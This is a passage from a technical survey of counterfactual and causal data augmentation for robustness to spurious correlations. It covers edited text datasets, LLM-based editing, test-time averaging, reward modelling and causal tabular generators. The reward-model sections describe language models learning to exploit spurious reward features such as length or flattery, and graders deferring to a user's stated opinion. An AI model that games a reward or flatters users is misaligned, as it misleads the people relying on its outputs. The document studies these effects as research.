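Randomising everything that differs between domains would avoid this problem, but it can discard useful information, as Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. The background in a camera-trap photograph varies between cameras, and a model may wrongly associate a particular tree or rock with a species. But the background also shows the habitat, which is a good clue to the species even at a new site.

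They therefore paste each animal only onto backgrounds from places where the same species occurs. This removes the link between the species and a particular camera but preserves its link with the habitat. For tissue images from different hospitals, they randomise the stain colour.

Gao and colleagues call these augmentations targeted and compare them with generic augmentations, which ignore the differences between domains, and domain-invariant ones, which randomise every feature that varies between domains. They prove that, in a linear model, targeted augmentation generalises better and needs fewer training domains. On three real datasets of animal photographs, tissue images and bird calls, it improved on the best previous results in new domains by 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points.

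Pasting animals onto matching habitats is a less complete intervention than pasting them onto random landscapes, because the background still predicts the label. Matching habitats work better if species keep their habitats at the new sites. If a species has moved into cities since the training photographs were taken, the habitat becomes a nuisance feature too, and random landscapes would be safer.

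## Counterfactual edits in text classifiers and reward models

Most of the image edits described so far change a nuisance feature and keep the label. In text, the reverse is also easy, because replacing one word can turn a negative film review into a positive one. Suppose that most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative and most reviews of romantic films are positive. An editor can then change a review in two ways:

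| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | This horror film is dull. | Negative |
| Label-flipping edit | This horror film is gripping. | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | This romantic film is dull. | Negative |

A classifier that relied on genre would give the first two reviews the same label and get one wrong. Training on this pair teaches the classifier to respond to "dull" and "gripping", and makes "horror" uninformative because the word appears once with each label. Training on the first and third reviews teaches the classifier that genre does not affect the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that label-preserving edits stop a model from reacting too much to a change, while label-flipping edits stop it from reacting too little.

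The two kinds of edit also have different effects on everything the editor leaves alone. Take the running example with the small mark that agrees with the label in 85% of images, and add a second stable feature, size, that agrees in 70%. Every original image gets one edited copy. The label-flipping edit changes the shape and the label, while the label-preserving edit changes only the colour. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label once the originals and the copies are combined:

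| Feature | Originals only | With label-flipping edits | With label-preserving edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (stable) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Size (stable) | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Colour (nuisance) | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Mark (unnoticed nuisance) | 85% | 50% | 85% |

If a feature agrees with the label in 90% of the originals, and an edit flips the label but leaves the feature unchanged, they agree in 10% of the copies, which averages to 50%. Label-flipping edits therefore stop the mark from predicting the label, even though nobody had noticed the mark. But they also make size useless, although size is a stable feature. Label-preserving edits affect only the colour, so a model trained on them would follow the mark.

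### Film reviews edited by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,440 film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

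The table gives accuracy, in percent, for a linear classifier based on word counts and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

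The last two rows use the same number of reviews. Replacing half of the originals with edits lowered scores on original reviews by less than 2 points and raised scores on edited ones by 33 points for the linear model and 9 for BERT. The linear model trained on originals had treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Both words lost their influence in the combined data because the editors had left them unchanged.

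High scores on edited reviews are weaker evidence of robustness than accuracy in other domains, since the test edits followed the same instructions as the training edits. Compared with training on the same number of unedited reviews, training with edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The edits improved accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and these three datasets.

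Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI of judging how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to a first (the premise). The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 73.5% on original pairs and 67.1% on edited ones. When trained on 8,300 unedited pairs instead, it scored 77.8% and 55.4%. Both tests were based on SNLI, so they don't show whether the edits would help on other kinds of text.

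### Edited inference data in a new domain

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on MultiNLI, which draws on ten sources of text. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more data, separately on three sets: the 8,300 pairs with edits, 8,300 unedited pairs, and the 1,700 pairs that the workers had edited, in their original form.

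Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MultiNLI, but the edited set did no better than an unedited set of the same size. Huang and colleagues found that the edited text was less varied, which probably explains the result. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set, because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence. They also cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so sets of equal size take roughly equal time to produce.

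One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This leaves the right answer unchanged but introduces a negation, which is a spurious clue to contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI. On this test, the model trained with edits did worse than either model trained without them, including the one that had seen only 1,700 pairs.

### Stable features that nobody edited

The size row in the table above shows Joshi and He's proposed explanation. An edit that changes one stable feature and flips the label makes every other stable feature look spurious. For instance, if all the edits replace "eating" with "drinking", a model can learn to rely only on verbs and miss a contradiction between "two children" and "three children".

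They make the argument precise for a linear model fitted by least squares. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature varies normally around an average that depends on the label. The stable and nuisance features are equally informative in training, but the nuisance features have no relation to the label in the test. Let *a* be the share of the stable signal that the edits cover, as measured by the squared distance between the class averages. The error is the mean squared difference from the best model that uses only stable features. Working through these assumptions gives

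error without edits = 1/6

error with edits = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

If the edits cover every stable feature, *a* is 1 and the error is zero. If they cover less than half of the stable signal, training on them is worse than not editing. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, 0.767, apparently because they treat the edited and unedited stable features as independent, although both depend on the label.

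They then sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on four types of edit, with 1,400 unedited pairs as the baseline:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
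| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words helped with other insertions but reduced accuracy by 14 points on negation, which fits the theory well. A similar experiment with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fits it less well. Training on replaced words or on replaced phrases beat the baseline on all five test sets, and in both cases the largest gain was on a different type of edit from the one used in training.

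Including more types of edit, with the total still at 1,400 examples, improved accuracy on MultiNLI more than adding examples did. Edited data gave higher accuracy than unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off with edited data but kept rising with unedited data. The effect of edits also varied by model. BERT did about equally well with and without them (60.2% and 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without.

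These findings explain much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. The task may also partly explain the success with film reviews. A long review expresses its verdict in many places, so an editor has to change several of them to get a coherent result, whereas changing one word is usually enough to reverse an inference.

The edits also strengthened the spurious link between negation and contradiction. Most SNLI hypotheses containing a negation were already contradictions, and the share was even higher in the edited data. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on examples designed to counter this link. Label-flipping edits neutralise only the features they leave unchanged, and here the editors had used negation to flip the label.

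Two later papers tried to fix the method. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) attributes the weak results to "myopia", meaning that models extract only some of the causal features from edited data. It adds two training constraints to counter this and reports gains of 1.0% to 5.9% in new domains. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal and uses a language model to write looser, more varied versions of each review. In some settings, these worked better than the human edits.

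Label-preserving edits avoid the problem of neglected stable features, but they require knowing which feature is the nuisance. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), Feder and colleagues use knowledge of the data's causal structure to decide what to rewrite in clinical notes and other texts. For example, if each hospital has its own writing style and mix of diagnoses, rewriting notes in other hospitals' styles while keeping their medical content breaks the link between style and diagnosis.

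### Language models as editors

Language models now make edits that once required crowd workers, which lowers the cost but not the need to decide what to change. *CoBA*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), makes this decision by a vote among classifiers:

1. A language model breaks the text into statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh".
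2. Several different classifiers, trained on the original data, identify the words that most affect their predictions.
3. Words that matter to a majority of the classifiers count as principal. Words that matter to only a few count as spurious.
4. The language model changes the statements with principal words so that the label flips, and keeps those with spurious words.
5. It writes a new text from the results, after CoBA has shuffled some of the remaining statements and deleted a few.

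The vote is useful because the classifiers rarely agreed on which words mattered most. On long film reviews, the most important words for all four classifiers overlapped by only 7% to 9%. But voting does not filter out a spurious correlation that most of the classifiers have learned. If most of them relied on "horror", CoBA would treat it as a principal word and could turn the dull horror film into a gripping romantic one. Genre would then change together with the label, so the correlation would remain. This is the same mistake as a reversed split in the graph methods.

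Jin and colleagues report that CoBA beat other augmentation methods in most of their comparisons on sentiment and inference. CoBA also reorders and deletes statements and swaps gendered words, so its overall gain does not show how much the label-flipping edits contribute.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) separates the editing from the sampling more clearly. A model given SNLI hypotheses without their premises was still right 61.6% of the time, because some phrases indicate the label. For example, all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" are contradictions.

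To break this link, a language model edits the premise to flip the label and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. "Nobody is" then appears equally often with entailment and contradiction. Two language models check every edit, and the method discards any that they do not both accept. Román Jaimes then fine-tuned a small model, already trained on SNLI, in two ways. The first used only the edited pairs and their originals. The second added an equal number of other SNLI pairs, drawn afresh in each pass through the data. Consistency is the share of original-edit pairs in which the model gets both right:

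| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edited pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| With added SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Consistency improved by the same amount with and without the added ordinary pairs, so the gain came from the edited data. The ordinary pairs only prevented the loss of accuracy on SNLI. Part of that loss may come from a change in label frequencies, because the neutral label made up a third of SNLI but only a sixth of the edited set. Adding ordinary pairs raises its share to a quarter.

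The sampling here mixes ordinary and edited data, which is not the same as balancing groups. Román Jaimes also measured consistency only on edits from his own pipeline, so the result shows that the model learned to handle this kind of edit, but not that it would generalise better to MultiNLI, where human edits had failed.

### Using edits to find out what a model relies on

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use edits as a diagnostic test instead of as training data. Their method looks for shortcuts, meaning spurious correlations that a model exploits, and proceeds in four stages:

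1. A language model looks at unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and check the association again on held-out data.
3. For patterns that the classifier seems to follow, a language model edits each pattern out of a sample of texts while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the classifier relies on the pattern.
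4. The confirmed patterns divide the training data into groups for balancing or reweighting.

Stage 3 matters because a model may not use every correlation in the data. On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests, but BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest patterns, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, affected neither model.

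On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment words that Ravuru and Srivastava tested counted as a shortcut. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, so the prediction should hardly change. The result shows that the classifier did not depend on those particular words, but it may still use sentiment words in general.

The edits helped explain the model's errors, but the improvements in accuracy came almost entirely from balancing the groups. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer of BERT on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier work had achieved with hand-labelled groups. This retraining used no edited text. Using only the patterns that passed a strict version of the edit test, instead of all ten that passed the statistical tests, accounted for 1.2 points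 of the gain, less than the standard deviation of 1.9 between runs.

### Averaging over edits at test time

A user who cannot retrain a model can edit its inputs instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of each input for every value of a known nuisance feature, then average the model's predictions:

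*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ *M*(*x* with the nuisance feature set to *s*)

*M* is the model's probability for label 1, and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1. With fixed weights, the average no longer depends on the nuisance feature's original value.

In the running example, suppose that a model trained on the original images has learned the exact probabilities. If the shape points to label 1, shape alone gives that label odds of 3 to 1. A matching colour multiplies the odds by 9 and the opposite colour divides them by 9, giving probabilities of 96.4% and 25%. Their average is 60.7%, which still favours label 1 but is lower than the 75% that shape alone justifies.

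The best weights are the probabilities of each colour given the shape. Shape and colour point to the same label in 70% of the training images, so the weights are 0.7 and 0.3:

0.7 × 96.4% + 0.3 × 25% = 75%

Matton and colleagues prove both points in general, if the edits are perfect and the nuisance and stable features are independent among examples with the same label. Fixed weights rank the examples correctly but give distorted probabilities, while the best weights also give the right probabilities. The best weights depend on the training data, which the user may not have, but the method can estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. If checks on unlabelled data suggest that the estimates are unreliable, the method uses equal weights instead.

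One of the two tests was grading solutions to mathematics problems. The nuisance feature was an added remark such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other test, models had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the nuisance feature. Fine-tuning used data with a strong spurious correlation, which the test data reversed. The table gives AUROC, averaged over six language models:

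| Method | Grading, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Grading, not fine-tuned | Occupation, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 | – | – |

The models are not trained after the edits, so resampling cannot explain these gains. The average did as well as fine-tuning on balanced data on the occupations task but not on grading, where the result varied with the type of fine-tuning. When the models had learned to predict both the text and the label, estimated weights gave 0.745 on grading, compared with 0.688 for balanced data.

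Without fine-tuning, the language models scored only 0.113 on grading, so they already had this bias and mostly repeated the user's opinion. The opinion was easy to edit because it was a separate sentence that a rule could replace. Changing the gender in a biography required another language model, and many nuisance features would be even harder to change.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

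Consistency training uses a similar comparison to train the model. The model first answers a prompt without a biasing cue, such as the user's opinion, and is then trained to give the same answer when the cue is added. This edit preserves the label, but the label is the model's own earlier answer, so the method needs no human labels. The penalty in RICE similarly discourages different outputs for an image and its transformed version.

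Averaging removes the cue's influence but requires several predictions per input, whereas consistency training requires extra computation only once, during training. However, consistency training can only make the model as good as it already is without the cue. In the grading test, the models that had not been fine-tuned reached an AUROC of just 0.619 when Matton and colleagues left out the opinion. Training them to match those answers would make them much less deferential but still poor at grading.

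The cue must also be irrelevant to the right answer. For example, a grader should ignore "I think this solution is wrong" because it gives no reason. But "The second line divides by zero" may be a valid objection, and a model that gives the same answer with and without it has learned to ignore evidence.

### Reward models

Reward models assign scores to a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The training data consist of questions with two answers, one of which a human or another model preferred. The usual model of these preferences is

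P(*A*₁ preferred to *A*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. Here the spurious correlation does more than cause errors, because training actively searches for answers that exploit it.

Ravuru and Srivastava found many such patterns in RewardBench2, a set of preferences for testing reward models. In the safety category, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with being preferred (odds ratio 161). In another category, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. They did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns.

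*Crome*, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses edits without requiring a list of nuisance features. It assumes that the quality of an answer depends only on a few causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance. The method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the causal attributes for the task.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred one.
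3. Crome takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches each pair to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so the pair counts as a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an existing reward model is wrong or uncertain, and trains on them together with the original data.

The ties deal with side effects of the rewriting. Suppose the reward model's score is *a* × accuracy + *b* × length, and a rewrite raises both accuracy and length by one unit. A preference for the rewrite only requires *a* + *b* to be large, so the model could rely entirely on length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, accuracy no longer counts but the answers still differ in length, so a tie requires *b* to be zero.

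A more flexible reward model could satisfy both conditions and still reward length, but only in answers that address the question. Ruling this out requires relevant answers that differ in length but not in quality, or pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome also helped when the reward model had to choose the best of several answers, and the benefit persisted as the number of answers increased. Larger sets are a harder test because they are more likely to include an answer with an unusual feature that the reward model scores too highly.

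An earlier method, RRM (2024), re-pairs existing answers across prompts without rewriting them. An answer to one question becomes a candidate answer to another, where it should lose to an answer written for that question. If preferred and rejected answers appear equally often on both sides, the longer answer wins only half of these comparisons, so length no longer predicts the result. But the comparisons train the reward model only to recognise relevance. Crome's rewritten pairs also train it to recognise which of two relevant answers is more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues similarly call re-pairing coarse because it does not isolate individual attributes.

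### When the editor shares the bias

All these methods rely on the editor changing only what it should. Otherwise, the edits can strengthen unwanted correlations, as the human edits to SNLI did between negation and contradiction.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. Ideal label-flipping edits lower the agreement between colour and label from 90% to 50%. Now suppose that in a fraction *b* of the edits, the editor also gives the figure the usual colour for its new label. Colour then agrees with the label in

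50% + 45% × *b*

of the combined data. Once *b* exceeds 56%, colour is again a better guide than shape, and ERM returns to it. If the editor always does this, the agreement rises to 95%, higher than in the original data.

A language model that edits text can share the biases of the models that wrote or judged the original data. In Crome, one model both lists the causal attributes and writes the edits. If that model treated flattery as part of helpfulness, it would add flattery to the improved answers, and the reward model would learn to score flattery higher. Attaching the pair of answers to an unrelated question would not reliably correct this, because the reward model could still learn to reward flattery in relevant answers.

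Crome's filter could make such errors more common, because an existing reward model can appear wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose that 10% of the new pairs have the wrong label and that the existing model identifies the better answer 80% of the time. Its choice then differs from 20% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. If the filter kept only the pairs where the model's choice and the label differ, 31% of those pairs would have the wrong label. Crome verifies the rewrites before this step, but the check is weaker if the verifier shares the editor's bias.

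Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk. UNMASK uses GPT-4o to write the edits and Qwen3-32B, from another developer, to check them. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right label. Román Jaimes requires two judges to agree, but one of them also writes the edits. Models from different developers may still share biases if they learned from similar text or human preferences.

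Another safeguard is to count suspicious features in the edited data before training. Joshi and He discovered the negation problem by comparing how often negation appeared with each label before and after editing, and the patterns in UNMASK could automate such counts. Matton and colleagues also check whether one version of the edited text is consistently much more probable than the others, which can happen if the editor writes less natural sentences for some values of the nuisance feature. Neither check would detect a bias in features that nobody thought to count or edit.

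## Training on data drawn from simulated causal models

Editing one value in a table, unlike repainting a figure, can require changes to other values. If an augmentation method raises the dose of a drug in a patient's record, for example, it should also change the patient's blood pressure, but not their age. A causal graph shows which values should change, and equations fitted to the data show by how much. Some methods fit one causal model to a real table and use it to generate new rows. Others simulate many random causal models and train a single network on data from all of them.

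### Shuffling the noise in one table

Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, start from one table and one causal graph without cycles. They assume a structural causal model with independent, additive noise, and call a variable's direct causes its parents:

*X*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(parents of *X*ⱼ) + *ε*ⱼ

Their method, CRB, works as follows:

1. For every variable that has parents, fit a regression that predicts the variable from them.
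2. Subtract each prediction from the recorded value and store the difference, called the residual.
3. To generate a new row, draw a value for each variable without parents from its column in the table.
4. Work down the graph. For each remaining variable, apply the fitted regression to the new parent values and add a randomly chosen residual.

Suppose *A* causes *B* and the table has the rows (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 6). Least squares gives *B* = 1 + 1.5*A*, with residuals of 0.5, −1 and 0.5. Combining *A* = 3 with the residual −1 gives the new row (3, 4.5). This row is plausible because the noise in *B* does not depend on *A*, so any residual could have occurred with any value of *A*.

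The new rows add knowledge of the graph, especially of its missing arrows, but no new measurements. In the two-variable example no arrow is missing, so a line fitted to many generated rows would be the same as the original one. Suppose now that *B* also causes *C*, and that *A* affects *C* only through *B*. A regression fitted to the original rows to predict *C* from *A* and *B* will give *A* a small weight by chance. In the generated rows, *C* depends on *B* alone, so the weight on *A* shrinks towards zero as the number of generated rows grows.

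With *N* original rows, one unnecessary weight in a linear regression adds about 1/*N* of the noise variance to the expected squared error, or 1% for 100 rows and 0.1% for 1,000. Gajewski and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, the benefit of knowing the graph is *C*/*N* for some constant *C*, so it is largest for small tables. Only constraints that involve the label's Markov boundary (its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects) improve predictions of the label.

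CRB does not remove a spurious correlation by itself. If it were fitted to a table of the cow-and-camel photographs, it would reproduce the link between landscape and animal. Simulating an intervention would require replacing the landscape's equation with a random draw, but Gajewski and colleagues leave the equations unchanged. They also test on data from the same source, so their experiments measure how well a predictor learns from few examples, not how well it performs under a distribution shift.

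### A device with a known causal graph

Researchers rarely know the true causal graph behind a real tabular dataset. The Causal Chamber, a laboratory device with light sources, polarisers and sensors, is an exception because its design determines which variables affect which others. Gajewski and colleagues took 100 rows of its measurements and trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict each variable from all the others, with and without augmentation.

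CRB had the lowest average error. Several other generators did worse than no augmentation at all, including a GAN for tables (CTGAN), a variational autoencoder (TVAE) and a method based on random forests (ARF). The table shows how much each method changed the mean squared error on the variables where it helped most and least:

| Method | Best change on any variable | Worst change on any variable |
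|---|---|---|
| CRB | −0.227 | +0.006 |
| Earlier graph-based method (ADMG) | 0.000 | +0.169 |
| ARF | −0.118 | +0.889 |
| CTGAN | −0.001 | +0.451 |
| Diffusion model (TabDDPM) | −0.016 | +0.244 |
| TVAE | +0.024 | +0.221 |

CRB's advantage shrank with more original rows, as the theory predicts. The comparison favours CRB because the device has no hidden confounders and only ADMG among the other generators received the graph.

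A separate experiment suggests that the generators did harm by distorting the independences between columns, which can happen even when the generated table resembles the original overall. Gajewski and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from known graphs, added generated rows, and ran an algorithm that infers a graph from the conditional independences in the data. The inferred graphs got worse as they added more rows from a GAN, an autoencoder or a diffusion model, but rows from CRB had no such effect.

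### Augmentation from independences alone

Teshima and Sugiyama introduced the earlier graph-based method in the table in 2021. It uses the independences implied by an acyclic directed mixed graph (ADMG), which can represent hidden common causes. For example, if *A* and *B* are independent, the method can recombine the values in the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) to add (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The procedure is harder when two variables are independent only for a given value of a third, because rows seldom share exactly the same value if the third variable is continuous. The method therefore weights the recombined rows by an estimate of how probable they are. These estimates depend on a smoothing width that has to be tuned, which Gajewski and colleagues consider a source of instability. CRB needs no density estimates, but it requires a graph without hidden confounders.

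Independences also fail to determine some causal directions. In each of the graphs *A* → *B* → *C*, *A* ← *B* ← *C* and *A* ← *B* → *C*, the only independence is between *A* and *C* given *B*, so a method that uses only independences treats all three alike. Under additive noise, residuals can indicate the direction. Regressing the effect on the cause gives residuals that are independent of the cause, but the reverse regression often gives residuals that depend on the effect. Gajewski and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that infers directions from non-normal noise. The algorithm did as well on data augmented with CRB as it had before augmentation, but worse on data augmented with the ADMG method.

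### What a wrong graph does

An unnecessary arrow in the graph is fairly harmless, because the regression will estimate its effect as close to zero, and CRB loses only part of its advantage. A missing arrow is worse. If the graph in the running example shows no connection between shape and label, the two will be independent in the generated rows, and a model trained on those rows will learn to ignore shape.

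A reversed arrow in a causal model can go unnoticed until somebody simulates an intervention. Suppose *A* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and *B* is *A* plus independent noise with the same distribution. A model with the arrow reversed, which generates *A* as *B*/2 plus noise, fits the data equally well. But if an intervention sets *B* to 2, *A* still averages 0 in the true model and averages 1 in the reversed one.

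Gajewski and colleagues also ran CRB with graphs that an algorithm had inferred from 100 rows. In this experiment, they trained the predictor on the generated rows alone, without the original ones. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over all the variables in each dataset:

| Training data | Causal Chamber | Cell proteins | Boston housing | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
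| Original rows | 0.422 | 0.998 | 0.364 | 0.587 | 0.679 |
| CRB | 0.383 | 0.766 | 0.457 | 0.635 | 0.689 |
| ADMG | 0.474 | 0.596 | 1.886 | 0.831 | 0.874 |
| TabDDPM | 0.483 | 0.545 | 0.371 | 0.586 | 0.757 |

CRB beat the original rows on two of the five datasets, the Causal Chamber and the protein data, but only the Causal Chamber result is clear, because the 95% interval on the protein data ran from 0.55 to 1.50. TabDDPM, which uses no graph, did better than CRB on three datasets. The ADMG method had five times the error of the original rows on the Boston housing data. Gajewski and colleagues warn that errors in the inferred graph can greatly reduce the benefit of their method, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since poorly fitted regressions would also produce bad rows.

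### Graph-based generation under interventions

Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, test predictors under interventions. They prove that the best predictor using only the target's direct causes also has the lowest worst-case loss over all interventions that leave the target's mechanism unchanged and keep its causes within the range already seen.

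Their generator is a normalising flow, a series of reversible transformations that turns random noise into data. In a G-causal flow, where *G* is the causal graph, each transformation produces one variable from its parents and its own noise. Unlike CRB, the flow does not require additive noise, but the user still has to supply the graph.

An example from the paper shows how a generator that ignores the graph can look accurate but be useless for prediction. In the true distribution, *X* is either *ε* or −*ε* with equal probability, and *Y* is its sign, so *X* predicts *Y* perfectly however small *ε* is. The generator always sets *X* to 0 and picks *Y* at random. The ordinary Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to produce the other, is only *ε*. Yet the lowest possible error in predicting *Y* from *X* rises from 0 to 1. Visentin and Cheridito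 therefore use a version of the distance that permits only moves consistent with the graph. They prove that if two distributions are close by this measure, their best achievable losses are also close.

They tested this on simulated linear models with ten variables, two of which were targets. Each intervention replaced the equation of one randomly chosen non-target variable. Under weak interventions, a regression on all the variables was more accurate than one on the direct causes alone, because the effects of a target also contain information about it. As the interventions became stronger, the worst-case error of the full regression rose quickly, while that of the regression on direct causes stayed stable. The median error of the full regression hardly changed, so its large errors occurred under only a minority of interventions.

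For the augmentation test, they trained several generators on 10,000 rows, drew 10,000 new rows from each, and fitted a causal regression to each new set. The regressions were robust with every generator because they used only direct causes as predictors. The generator affected only their accuracy, and worst-case error was much higher with an ordinary flow or a variational autoencoder than with the G-causal flow. Each synthetic dataset was the same size as the original, so the test measures how faithful the generators are but not whether extra rows help.

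A second simulation used portfolios of 100 stocks whose returns depended on 20 market factors. The portfolio that used the causal structure kept its return-to-risk ratio under a wide range of interventions, while the ratios of the other portfolios fell rapidly. In both simulations, the causal graph was correct by construction.

### Pretraining on many simulated models

If nobody knows the graph, a network can instead learn from tables generated by many different graphs. TabPFN, a network for predicting one column of a table from the others, made this approach popular. Its training repeats these steps:

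1. Draw a random graph and random equations for its variables.
2. Generate a table from this model and choose one column as the label.
3. Hide the label in some of the rows.
4. Have the network read the whole table and predict the hidden labels, then adjust its weights to reduce the error.

After training, the network reads a real table with some missing labels and predicts them in a single pass, without changing its weights. The idea resembles domain randomisation for robots, where reality should look like one more random simulation. In theory, the ideal network averages over all the models that could have produced the table:

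p(*y* | *x*, table) = Σ p(*y* | *x*, model) × p(model | table)

The network never calculates this sum. It learns to approximate the result because that is what minimises its average error in training.

*Do-PFN* (2025) extends the method to interventions. Its network takes a table of ordinary observations from a simulated model and learns to predict what would happen after an intervention in the same model. In the reversed-arrow example, the data cannot show whether *A* causes *B* or the reverse. If both are equally likely and *B* is set to 2, predicting 0.5 for *A* minimises the expected squared error. This is halfway between the two models' predictions of 0 and 1, and its error is smaller than that of choosing the wrong model.

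The same averaging limits what simulated interventions can teach a network about spurious features. In the running example, randomising colour in the unlabelled rows of enough training tables would make shape the better guide. But the columns of a simulated table have no meaningful names. If the simulator is equally likely to randomise either feature, with probability *q*, the expected rates of agreement are

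colour: 90% − 40% × *q*

shape: 75% − 25% × *q*

Colour remains the better predictor for every *q* below 1. The network learns to make less confident predictions, but it still bases them on colour unless the table contains evidence of which feature is likely to change.

One such indication is a change that has already begun. According to Li, Song and colleagues (2026) in *TAFFY*, *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) trains a network on data from simulated models whose equations change over time, and gives the network the period each row comes from. If colour agreed with the label in 90% of rows in the first year, 80% in the second and 70% in the third, a network trained this way could extrapolate to about 60% in the fourth and give shape more weight.

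### Several environments in one table

TAFFY itself does not tell the network where a row comes from. Half of its training tables come from a single simulated model. Each of the others pools equal numbers of rows from two to four environments, all derived from the same model. One environment is the unmodified model, and each of the rest applies one of five changes:

| Change | How TAFFY makes it | What stays the same |
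|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Draws rows with some labels more often | Features given the label |
| Covariate shift | Draws rows near a random point more often | Label given the features |
| Conditional shift | Does the same separately within each label | Frequency of each label |
| Hard intervention | Sets the chosen variables to constants | All other equations |
| Soft intervention | Redraws the parameters of the chosen variables' equations | The graph and all other equations |

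The first three changes only reweight rows, as resampling does. For label and covariate shift, the probability of drawing a row is proportional to exp(*τs*), where the score *s* depends on the label or on the distance to a random point. Li and colleagues adjust *τ* until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions is 0.1. This changes a 50/50 split between two labels to about 72/28.

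TAFFY applies the two interventions to the simulated model before the model generates any rows. It intervenes on 5% of the variables other than the label, and always on at least one. The effects spread to all downstream variables, which can include the label.

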